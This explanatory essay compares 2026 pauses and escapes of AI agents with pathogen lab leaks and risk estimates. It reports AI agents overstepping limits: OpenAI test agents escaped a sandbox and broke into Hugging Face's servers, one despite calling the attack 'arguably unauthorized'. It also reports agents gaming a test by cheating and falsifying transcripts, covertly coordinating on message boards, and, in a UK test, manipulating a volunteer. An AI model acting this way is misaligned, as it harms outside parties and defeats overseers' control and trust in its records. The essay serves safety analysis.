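AI companies paused some of their work in 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI added that it had kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills. In late September, after an agent evaded its network restrictions, OpenAI announced a much wider pause of training, evaluation and the use of tools by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

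Like the 2014 pause, these pauses followed accidents, but the companies chose to pause, while the 2014 pause came from a government. A closer precedent is the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, which combine genes from different organisms. The National Academy of Sciences called for the moratorium, and scientists voluntarily agreed to it before anyone had been harmed.

| Pause | Who decided | What stopped | How it ended |
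|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists | Experiments with the new technique | A conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety principles |
| Gain-of-function, 2014 | US government | New federal funding for some flu, SARS and MERS experiments | A review framework replaced it in 2017 |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | The company | One kind of training on its latest models | The company resumed after two weeks |
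| OpenAI, September 2026 | The company | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | The company set its own condition for resuming training |

The pauses of 1974 and 2014 both ended with rules that outsiders could read and criticise. A company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses, and outsiders have to trust its judgement that the danger has passed. The 1974 scientists probably found waiting easier, because their technique had no practical application yet and nobody was losing customers. Critics still faulted them for writing their own rules to avoid government oversight, and the same criticism applies to AI companies.

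A pause in AI development also differs from a pause in gain-of-function research because an AI company can stop making its models more capable and continue its safety research. When the government stopped funding gain-of-function experiments, it stopped studies that their defenders considered preparation for a pandemic. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) includes the separation between capability and safety work in a mathematical model. In the model, a company at full speed spends half of its computing power on making its AI more capable and 5% on safety, and after 18 months it has AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain.

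A six-month pause in that model would give safety researchers a third more time. If the company also moved the idle half of its computing power to safety, the researchers would have 11 times as much computing power each month. In six months they would use nearly four times as much as they would otherwise have had in the whole 18 months, assuming the company's total computing power stayed the same. Insight does not grow in proportion to computing power, so the real gain would be smaller. But the value of a pause depends on what the company does during it. OpenAI's September pause also stopped evaluations, and Anthropic's August pause also stopped outside tests, so both companies gave up some safety work.

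Many people who work at AI companies want the government to be able to slow the whole industry. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported that about 1,337 employees had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, including senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

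The letter's signatories want a way to carry out a pause, though they do not ask for one. US officials already had a way in 2014 because they controlled the grants. Wain-Hobson complains that resistance from researchers has been the one constant in the gain-of-function dispute. In AI, by contrast, some of the most senior researchers are asking for help with restraint. They might be more willing to cooperate with a pause than virologists were, though signing a letter is much easier than delaying a product.

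### A ban on virus research as a rehearsal

Some people concerned about AI have suggested campaigning for a ban on gain-of-function research as practice for banning dangerous AI. The online forum post *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* sets out the reasoning. Campaigners would learn what works, or at least what doesn't. The author thinks mistakes would matter less than in an AI campaign, because biological risks are much less likely than AI to kill everyone. A clumsy attempt to regulate AI without this practice might turn the industry against regulation, or lead one political party to oppose whatever the other supports.

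The author was unsure about the plan and vaguely recalled that leading biosecurity experts were not focusing on a ban because they saw easier ways to make progress. There is also an ethical objection. If dangerous gain-of-function research deserves a ban, that is the reason to support one, but if it is valuable, as ASM believes, campaigners would be sacrificing other people's work, and possibly some protection against disease, to gain experience.

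The US has now barred federal funding for this research, following a pandemic that many people blame on a laboratory and an election that brought opponents of the research to power. Campaigners can't arrange equivalent events for AI, and they would not want to wait for a catastrophe. The ban also works by withholding grants, which would barely affect a private AI company. The author's hope that the issue would stay clear of party politics was also optimistic, since The New Atlantis reports that Americans' views on where COVID-19 came from now follow party lines.

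Mirror life is a more encouraging example. These hypothetical organisms, made from mirror images of the usual biological molecules, might evade immune systems. Scientists published their concerns in 2024, before anyone could build such an organism, and the 2026 policy bars federal funding for creating one. Wain-Hobson thinks this went much faster than the flu dispute because no powerful institution was defending the research. Some of the world's richest companies back AI, so campaigners can expect more resistance than either group of biologists met. They might do better by opposing systems that nobody has built or sold yet. The Future of Life Institute tried this in 2025, when it called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely.

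A law against privately funded gain-of-function research would be much better practice for restricting frontier AI development, because Congress would have to stop work that it doesn't pay for. The 2026 policy leaves private research to a working group, which will explore regulations and legislation.

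## Lab leaks and AI systems that leave their test environments

Many people fear gain-of-function research because dangerous organisms have escaped from laboratories before. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face. (An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs, as well as produce text.) Within a day of the announcement, people were calling the break-in a lab leak.

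### Organisms that got out

The last person to die of smallpox worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, fell ill in August 1978 and died the following month, nearly a year after the last natural case. Investigators never determined how the virus reached her.

In April 1979, anthrax spores from a Soviet military plant drifted over the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. In 1992, Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible.

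The SARS coronavirus, which killed almost 800 people in 2003, escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing within a year of the epidemic's end. The Singapore and Taiwan accidents each infected one researcher. The Beijing outbreak made nine people ill, one of whom died. In 2007 the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease in livestock escaped from the Pirbright research site in southern England, probably through leaking drains, and reached nearby farms.

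Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, so the Sverdlovsk outbreak could not grow into an epidemic. SARS could have started a new epidemic, but health workers stopped it by tracing and isolating people who had been exposed. None of these accidents caused a pandemic. The 1977 flu pandemic is the strongest candidate for one that began with an accident. The strain was almost identical to viruses from the 1950s, and many scientists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

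### What is known about the origin of COVID-19

The phrase "lab leak" gets much of its emotional force from COVID-19, although nobody has established that the virus came from a laboratory. Science-Based Medicine, a website run by doctors and scientists, wrote in March 2026 that the science still supports a natural origin as much more likely. Many of the earliest known patients lived near or had links to a Wuhan market that sold live wild animals. Researchers also found the virus there in samples that contained genetic material from animals able to catch it, but nobody has found an infected animal from the market.

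People who suspect that Covid-19 came from a laboratory point out that the Wuhan Institute of Virology studied bat coronaviruses in the city where the outbreak began, and that China has withheld records. No public evidence shows that the institute had the virus before the outbreak. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group concluded that the available evidence favoured a spillover from animals. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied the information needed to investigate one.

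American intelligence agencies are more divided than scientists about the origin of COVID. According to GZERO Media's *Lessons from the COVID lab-leak fiasco*, the FBI had concluded by early 2023, with "moderate confidence", that a laboratory was the likely source, and the Department of Energy agreed with "low confidence". Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural origin, also with low confidence. In January 2025 the CIA, previously undecided, favoured a laboratory origin with low confidence. Low confidence means that an agency's information is thin or hard to corroborate. The agencies have kept much of their reasoning secret, so outsiders can check the scientists' evidence much more easily than theirs.

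The 1978 smallpox outbreak in Birmingham and the 2004 SARS outbreak in Beijing are reason enough to take laboratory accidents seriously, whether or not COVID-19 came from a lab. Anyone who argues for AI rules by saying that a lab leak caused COVID-19 is relying on a disputed claim when they could cite these undisputed cases instead.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack computer systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it already sold, and the other was a research prototype it never planned to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. To find the most the models could do, OpenAI made them less likely to refuse and left off the filters that block hacking in its commercial products (OpenAI, 2026).

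Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet connection. It could fetch software only through an internet-connected server inside OpenAI. OpenAI also intended the agents to work separately from one another.

These barriers had been failing since May. In its technical report, OpenAI describes an agent that left a note on the software server on 12 May, asking other agents for a file it needed. Other agents found the note and added their own, so the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents were also using the server to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the message board, but the people on call advised that the test could continue.

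On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the known security holes and resumed testing on 7 July. The people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, and by the evening of 8 July the agents had a new message board.

Most of what outsiders know about the following days comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, three researchers whom OpenAI let into its offices for six days. Two work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The agents on the board exchanged more than 70,000 messages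 and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI had also trained the prototype to be persistent and to work with other agents.

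OpenAI first said that the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed more interested in how the test was scored. Most had already obtained the correct code by cheating, but they expected the scoring software to check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the software did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

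Between 11 and 13 July, the agents used exposed login details and previously unknown software flaws to run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They gained administrator-level control over parts of the company's internal network and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

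Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion. Sherman (2026) recounts in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading American AI models, but their safeguards blocked the material, so it used a Chinese open-source model instead. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data.

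*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in while investigating a separate attack by agents on its own systems. After an alert about that attack on 19 July, investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. OpenAI made the connection because Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them in response to the break-in. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

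OpenAI took nine days to realise that its agents had run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and announced it a day later. But the announcement came eight weeks after agents first got onto the internet through the server, and OpenAI did not publish its full report until 26 August.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though the researchers said it had made no undisclosed cuts that mattered to their conclusions. The account of the missed warnings in May and June comes from OpenAI itself. The company had little reason to invent them, but no independent investigator has checked whether there were more.

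### Other tests that went wrong

CNN reported that earlier in 2026 Anthropic had told a model to break out of its sandbox, and that the model did so and then emailed a researcher, although it was not supposed to be able to.

After OpenAI's disclosure, other developers checked their own tests. According to The AZB's *AI Safety Fears Grow as Rogue Models Test the Limits of Control*, Anthropic found three cases among thousands in which its Claude models got onto the internet. The biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (2026) reported that the models had hacked three companies. A Meta model reached another company's systems after a configuration error at an outside testing firm.

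Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, disclosed in August that agents had acted outside their instructions on the open internet in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%). In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. On the same day, OpenAI disclosed more escapes from tests, including one in which an agent broke into a real website (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*).

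"Leak" describes some of these incidents better than others. The British institute had deliberately given its agents internet access and disabled some safety filters, so the agents had no barrier to get past. In the Meta case, people had left a way out by mistake. OpenAI's agents had to defeat a barrier, so their case is the most worrying evidence of the three about what the models can do.

### Who called it a lab leak

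Before the incident, a former OpenAI employee compared companies that use unreleased AI internally to biology laboratories that test new pathogens, because an accident in either could harm outsiders. In the post, *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, the employee asked companies to keep records of all such use and check them for misbehaviour. A commenter called the comparison a "cached analogy", one that people use out of habit, and thought test flights of new aircraft would fit better. The author replied that the biology comparison also conveyed that a breach might be irreversible.

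On 22 July 2026, the day after OpenAI's announcement, *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company’s servers* (Gold, 2026) explained the event to CNN's audience by comparing it to an engineered virus getting out of one laboratory and turning up in the one next door. The next day, *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) used the comparison in an argument about regulation, pointing out that biologists who experiment on dangerous viruses work under strict rules, while no such rules exist to stop AI agents escaping.

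An online newsletter used the label in a headline on 22 July, *OpenAI's Lab Leak*. The article reported Peter Wildeford's argument that rules triggered by a model's public release would not have covered the prototype. Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, wanted the government to be able to see what companies use internally.

In an August column in the Washington Examiner, Joe Borelli compared AI development to gain-of-function research and wrote that AI had already had "its own version of 'lab leaks'". He wanted to require companies to report AI incidents, so that the public would not depend on their goodwill. He also treats the laboratory origin of COVID-19 as fact, which makes a sensible proposal look more doubtful than it is.

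IBTimes UK's *AI 'Lab Leaks' Could Be Harder to Contain Than COVID* attributes the term "lab leaks" to unnamed "security researchers". The article argues that a pathogen needs a host, a border and time, whereas an AI agent needs only an open connection.

### From hazard to recall

A stage-by-stage comparison shows where the two kinds of accident are alike.

| Stage | Escape from a laboratory | OpenAI's agents |
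|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An organism that causes disease | Models skilled at hacking, with safeguards reduced |
| Barrier | Filters, sealed rooms, treated waste | Isolated virtual computers and one controlled route for software |
| Breach | An infected worker, a faulty filter or a drain | Agents looked for flaws and exploited them |
| Spread | From host to host, or through the air | Commands went to outside computers; agents shared methods and credentials |
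| Detection | Often when somebody falls ill | Hugging Face noticed first, then OpenAI |
| Recall | Isolation, vaccination or culling | OpenAI cancelled credentials, stopped the tests and locked up the models |

Laboratories and AI test environments are most alike in their barriers. A laboratory cannot be completely sealed, because people, air and waste have to pass in and out. OpenAI's agents needed software to do their work, so OpenAI gave them a way to fetch it. The hazard escaped through the drains at Pirbright and through the software server in OpenAI's case, both routine services that people had to trust.

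The comparison is weakest in how the escape happens, because a pathogen does not search for a way out, or for another one after a laboratory fixes a leak. OpenAI's models used a great deal of computing power searching for a way onto the internet. In early July, engineers closed the routes they knew about, and the agents found another within days.

OpenAI therefore needed protection against both an intruder and an accident. In a biology laboratory, these protections are called biosecurity and biosafety. An important difference is that OpenAI's intruder started on the inside. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told CNN that instead of testing such models over the cloud, companies might have to fly engineers to a data centre to plug directly into an isolated network.

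The hazard also depended on the test, whereas smallpox is dangerous whether or not anyone is studying it. OpenAI had asked the models to practise attacks and had reduced the safeguards that customers' versions have. The company says the safeguards in its products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. If so, the incident is little evidence of what GPT-5.6 Sol would do for an ordinary customer. It is more relevant to the next test, because a developer that wants to know a model's full abilities will have to reduce the safeguards again.

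The agents also differed from an escaped virus in that they kept running on OpenAI's computers and sent commands to Hugging Face's, much as a human hacker works remotely. An AI system that copied itself onto other people's machines would be closer to an escaped virus, and it would then also matter how fast the copies could multiply.

However, Wijk and colleagues found that participation did spread among the agents, with more than 90% of the 533 active on the board during the main attack quickly joining in. Cleaning the server did not remove what the prototype had learned. OpenAI had trained it while agents were using the first message board, and it drove the construction of the second. On 19 July a different model used access material that earlier agents had left behind. Hospitals face a similar problem when a germ survives on surfaces after the patient has left.

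Detection should be easier with AI than with pathogens, because computers record what agents do. The investigators could read more than a thousand complete transcripts, and Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 of the attacker's actions. But agents, unlike viruses, can falsify these records. They had experimented with doing so to fool the scoring software, and Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale.

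The comparison with COVID-19 is most misleading about whether an escaped threat can be shut down, because OpenAI could shut down its models and nobody could do that to the virus. The agents did move faster than any virus, going from one foothold to control of several Hugging Face systems in under 13 hours, so IBTimes UK is right that people have less time to react. But within hours of the alert, OpenAI staff were removing accounts the agents had created and closing the message board. By 23 July they had shut down the known versions of the prototype's model family and restricted access to the files, though they found one more version on 29 July. They could do this because OpenAI still controlled the models, and it would have lost that control if it had published them or a thief had copied them.

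### "Escape" and the people in charge

Some critics object to calling these events escapes. Leah Siskind, a former US homeland-security official, argues in The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026) that companies present such events as things that happened to them. In OpenAI's case, people reduced the safety limits, designed the sandbox, and gave the agents a tool that could reach the internet. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that letting the agent get so far was "probably slightly reckless".

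In *‘Going rogue’*, Ahmed (2026) makes the same complaint about the word "rogue". He argues that it is convenient for AI companies because people will hold the humans less responsible if they think of the agents as acting on their own. He quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks such language makes the problem of control even harder. Seth said that in the Anthropic case, the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do".

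OpenAI's own timeline supports the charge of negligence. Staff saw warning signs in May, and the people on call in June knew that the agents were using a message board, yet OpenAI restarted the tests in July under leaders who did not know this. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report showed that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some of the signs could have triggered an earlier response.

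But Seth's description fits OpenAI's agents badly. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, and one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, then went ahead anyway. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts the word "rogue" if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, without implying that the model had developed malicious goals of its own.

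Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that companies are responsible for their models and that they do not fully control them. The column's writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The two claims are compatible, because a company that cannot fully control something has more reason to be careful with it. The column also rejects the idea that the episode was a marketing stunt, which seems unlikely because Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to the police before anyone connected it with OpenAI.

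Mogull (2026), an analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, prefers a comparison to industrial accidents in *Downwind of the Labs*. Governments regulate chemical plants because a toxic cloud can drift over a town whose residents never agreed to the risk. Hugging Face likewise never agreed to OpenAI's tests. Mogull slightly overstates the case when he writes that the victim had no relationship at all with the company that caused the harm, since OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer. His main point still holds, because buying a service doesn't give the customer permission to attack it.

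Comparing an AI escape to an industrial accident instead of a lab leak makes it clearer that somebody owns the plant and ought to pay for the damage. The comparison also covers ordinary businesses that run AI agents but that few people would call laboratories. But it shares the main weakness of the lab leak comparison, because neither a toxic cloud nor a virus looks for a way out. The two comparisons can also describe the same event, as at Sverdlovsk, where the victims lived or worked downwind of a plant that made anthrax.

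Calling something a lab leak does not excuse the laboratory. WHO had raised concerns about the Birmingham laboratory before Parker fell ill. An official review of Pirbright found that people had known for years that the drains needed replacing, but the organisations involved had not provided the money. People who believe that COVID-19 came from a laboratory usually blame the scientists there. On this point, "leak" is a better word than "escape" because it directs attention to the container and whoever was supposed to maintain it.

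It also supports Borelli's proposal that companies be required to report their accidents. Soviet officials hid the cause of the Sverdlovsk deaths for 13 years. Anthropic reported its breaches only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted other companies to check their own tests.

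## Accident estimates for pathogen laboratories and whether AI can borrow them

Records of past accidents can show how often laboratories leak. During the US pause on gain-of-function funding that began in 2014, scientists on both sides of the debate used the same government records to estimate the chance that a flu experiment would start a pandemic. Their estimates differed by a factor of about 40 million. AI developers now disclose accidents too, and researchers could in principle use the same method to estimate risk from them.

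### Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) multiplied the chance of an accident by its consequences. They supported the pause in this research and offered their calculation as a sketch of the fuller assessment they wanted.

One estimate starts with accidents that US laboratories reported to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). From 2004 to 2010, workers in laboratories at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3), the second strictest of four levels, caught four infections from the pathogens that the government regulates most tightly. The records covered 2,044 laboratory-years, where a laboratory-year is one laboratory working for a year, so the chance of infection was about 0.2% per laboratory-year.

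The next step was to estimate the chance that an infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak. Models of flu gave values from 5% to 60%. Multiplying 0.2% by these figures gives about a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of such an outbreak per laboratory-year.

To estimate the death toll, they assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people, the same share as in past flu pandemics, and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. The 60% figure is close to the death rate among confirmed human cases of H5N1 bird flu.

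- Low: 0.24 × 7 billion × 0.01 ≈ 17 million deaths
- High: 0.38 × 7 billion × 0.60 ≈ 1.6 billion deaths

The article gives a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. The 2 million looks like a mistake, because the final estimate of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year requires a low figure of about 20 million.

Lipsitch and Inglesby also used records from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, whose staff had three accidental infections in 634,500 hours of BSL-3 work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. That is five times the CDC rate for a whole laboratory. Since most laboratories have several workers, the two rates differ by much more than a factor of five when both are measured per worker.

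An expected death toll is an average, and in nearly every laboratory-year nobody would die. Rozell (2015), in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research*, pointed out that a 0.1% chance of 999 deaths has the same expected toll as a 99.9% chance of one death, though few people would treat the two risks alike.

### Fouchier's 33 billion years

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, led one of the two H5N1 experiments that started the dispute. When Lipsitch presented his estimate at a symposium in December 2014, Fouchier replied, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense."

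The next month, Fouchier published his own estimate in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He started from the same CDC records and adjusted them for the precautions in his laboratory. He concluded that an infection there would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years.

| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by about | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Count only viral infections | 4 | CDC recorded none, so he used "less than one" |
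| Ten people with access, against an average of 34 | 3.4 | CDC records and his own staff |
| Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | His assumption |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 | 65% effectiveness in healthy adults |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | 80% effectiveness |
| Treated staff shed less virus | 100 | His assumption, with some studies in support |
| Quarantine | 100 | One contact at most, instead of about 100 |
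| A virus adapted to ferrets | 2 | His assumption |

The adjustments for infection, from the first row of the table to the row for drugs, multiply to about 2,000. Those for spread multiply to 20,000, so the two estimates differ by a factor of 40 million. Most of that gap comes from three round numbers, the 10 and the two 100s. Without them, the factor would be about 400.

Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), called the factor of 10 arbitrary and said that Fouchier had no data on the effect of quarantine. They thought drugs and vaccines would make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. They also said he had counted some protection twice, because many of the workers in the CDC records had already received vaccines and prompt treatment.

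Lipsitch and Inglesby's best objection is that Fouchier treated no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years as a rate below 1 in 2,044. An event can be fairly common and still not happen in a limited period. If the chance per year is p, the chance of seeing nothing in n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as the upper limit. Here it is 3/2,044, or 0.15%, about three-quarters of Lipsitch and Inglesby's own rate. Many of those laboratories did not work on viruses at BSL-3, so the proper limit is higher.

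Fouchier also multiplied his safeguards together as if each would fail independently, but an unnoticed infection defeats both the drugs and the quarantine. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite a simulation in which roughly 5% to 15% of infections went undetected. If 5% go undetected, even a perfect quarantine can't reduce the spread by more than a factor of 20. None of the safeguards helps if someone carries the virus out of the laboratory by mistake. In three accidents at the CDC, staff sent dangerous material to other laboratories, believing it was harmless.

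In *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* (April 2015), Fouchier conceded that the factor of 10 was an assumption that needed more analysis. He also accepted that vaccines were not readily available for some flu strains and that biosafety measures could not stop deliberate theft. But he didn't see how the CDC accidents affected his calculation, because nobody had been infected.

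*Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time* (Klotz, 2015) argues that the risk from all laboratories together matters more than the risk from one. If each of n laboratories has a chance P of an escape each year, the chance of at least one escape in y years is 1 − (1 − P)^(yn). With Fouchier's estimate of P, one in a million, 30 laboratories working for ten years have a 0.03% chance of an escape. Klotz then assumed a 10% chance that an escape would cause a pandemic, and 140 million deaths if it did, so the expected number of deaths is 4,200. Fouchier's much lower estimate of the chance of spread would reduce that to about one death.

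Klotz and Fouchier also disagreed about how many laboratories there were. Klotz guessed 30, and Fouchier knew of "just over a handful". *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* cites a later count of 14 in 2017.

The US government then paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, for an independent assessment. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the firm put the chance of an American accident causing a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate would imply 0.15% to 1.5% a year if about 15 US laboratories did this work, which was Klotz's count of those under the funding pause. Gryphon's estimate was lower than theirs, but far closer to it than to Fouchier's. Two of the firm's staff, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), later called for the basic research on laboratory safety that such estimates require, in *Basic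 Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*.

### The same formula for AI

Both sides in the flu dispute were filling in the same formula:

**expected harm = units of activity × chance of escape per unit × chance of uncontrolled spread after an escape × harm if it spreads**

The formula suits laboratories because researchers know what has to happen between an accident and a pandemic. They can estimate each step from accident records and models of disease, as *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* notes, even though the records are incomplete. For AI, only the chance of escape has a figure, and it comes from a single test.

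| Quantity | Flu laboratories | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Units of activity | Laboratory-years or worker-years | Training runs, test runs or agent-hours, with no public total |
| Chance of escape | 4 infections in 2,044 laboratory-years | 10 runs out of 122 in one test |
| Chance of uncontrolled spread | 5% to 60%, from models | No data |
| Harm if it spreads | 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths | No data |

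The choice of unit can greatly change the estimated failure rate. About 700 of OpenAI's tens of thousands of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so the failure rate per agent was a few per cent at most, but the rate per evaluation was 100 per cent (one failure in one evaluation). Agent-hours would account for agents running for different lengths of time. However, a single rate per agent-hour treats every hour as equally risky, and an agent that has run out of permitted options may be more dangerous in its tenth hour than in its first.

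Flu researchers can estimate spread from past outbreaks and from how many people each person meets. Nobody has comparable data for AI, and there is no agreed definition of "uncontrolled".

A clean record so far would be weak evidence of safety. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) collects 22 incidents. Even if none of them had spread out of control, the chance that the next one would could still be as high as 13%, by the same reasoning as the upper limit for viral infections. That figure assumes the next incident involves similar models. Flu hardly changed in the seven years CDC took to record four infections, but AI developers may replace their best models several times a year.

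Multiplying the failure rates of safeguards would be even riskier for AI than it was for Fouchier's laboratory, because a model that is good enough at hacking to get out of a sandbox may also be good enough to hide from monitoring. If a developer estimates that the sandbox and the monitoring each fail once in a hundred runs, and concludes that both fail together once in 10,000, that estimate may be too low.

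### Ten runs out of 122

In a hacking test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents acted outside their instructions in 10 of 122 runs, a raw rate of 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 4% to 15%.

That average hides large differences between the seven models. The figures in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) imply this breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
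|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 8.2% therefore depends on how often AISI ran each model. For Mythos 5 alone, the rate was 21%. All 44 runs of the other five models were clean, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

The AISI runs were not independent either. One agent left behind accounts and instructions, which later agents found and used. If a laboratory worker infected several colleagues, an epidemiologist would count one escape followed by spread. Counting the runs this way would lower the rate.

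AISI had also made trouble more likely. It allowed internet access, disabled safety filters and did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by permitted means. The faulty prompt does not explain every violation, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

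AISI's 8.2% rate is hard to apply outside the test. Across a million ordinary agent sessions, it would mean 82,000 in which an agent acted against strangers, but AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing and says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. The rate comes from one test over a few days, while the CDC figure came from all the registered laboratories in a country over seven years, and people still argued about whether that figure applied to Fouchier's laboratory.

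Most of the unsanctioned actions were closer to near-misses than to escapes. None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox, and the most serious unsanctioned attempts failed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines a near-miss as an unplanned event that causes no loss but could have done so under different conditions.

### What developers would have to count

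Near-misses are valuable because they are much more common than disasters. From 2004 to 2010, the CDC received 639 reports of possible releases but only 11 of infections, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. An AI developer could record every attempt by its models to reach a blocked address or use a stolen password, including failed ones.

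Those records would also need to include the total number of runs. Twenty incidents would be alarming in a thousand runs but might not be in ten million. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends getting such totals from the organisations that run the systems, because public databases mostly capture conspicuous failures. It cites aviation's confidential reporting system as a mature example of recording near-misses. Laws that require companies to report serious incidents would provide only the number of incidents unless they also required a count of runs.

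The 22 incidents show how far AI is from this. Twelve occurred in evaluations, six in other internal tests and only one in deployment. Tests may be more dangerous than ordinary use, or testers may just look harder for incidents. For nine of the incidents, it is unclear from the published reports whether the agent could have completed its task by permitted means, so nobody can tell whether impossible tasks make misbehaviour more likely.

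### Recent attempts to quantify AI risk

Researchers have begun building numerical models of AI risk, though *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the field as "still in its infancy". The most developed work concerns misuse. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a method that starts with the historical rate of some harm. Experts then estimate how much an AI model with given test scores would add to that rate. A computer combines their estimates by drawing thousands of random values from the range the experts consider plausible.

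Barrett and colleagues applied this method to cyberattacks, which have a long history to start from, unlike AI systems escaping human control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) leaves to future research how likely loss of control is and how far anyone can extrapolate from smaller incidents.

Experts can supply numbers where data are missing, but three round numbers from one expert, Fouchier, changed the result 100,000-fold. Asking many experts would expose such disagreements but wouldn't show who was right. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that people give too much weight to recent, high-profile failures, so a survey taken just after the Hugging Face attack might produce higher estimates than one taken just before it. The method's developers have also tried using language models in place of human experts, which raises the question of whether a model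 can judge the risk from models.

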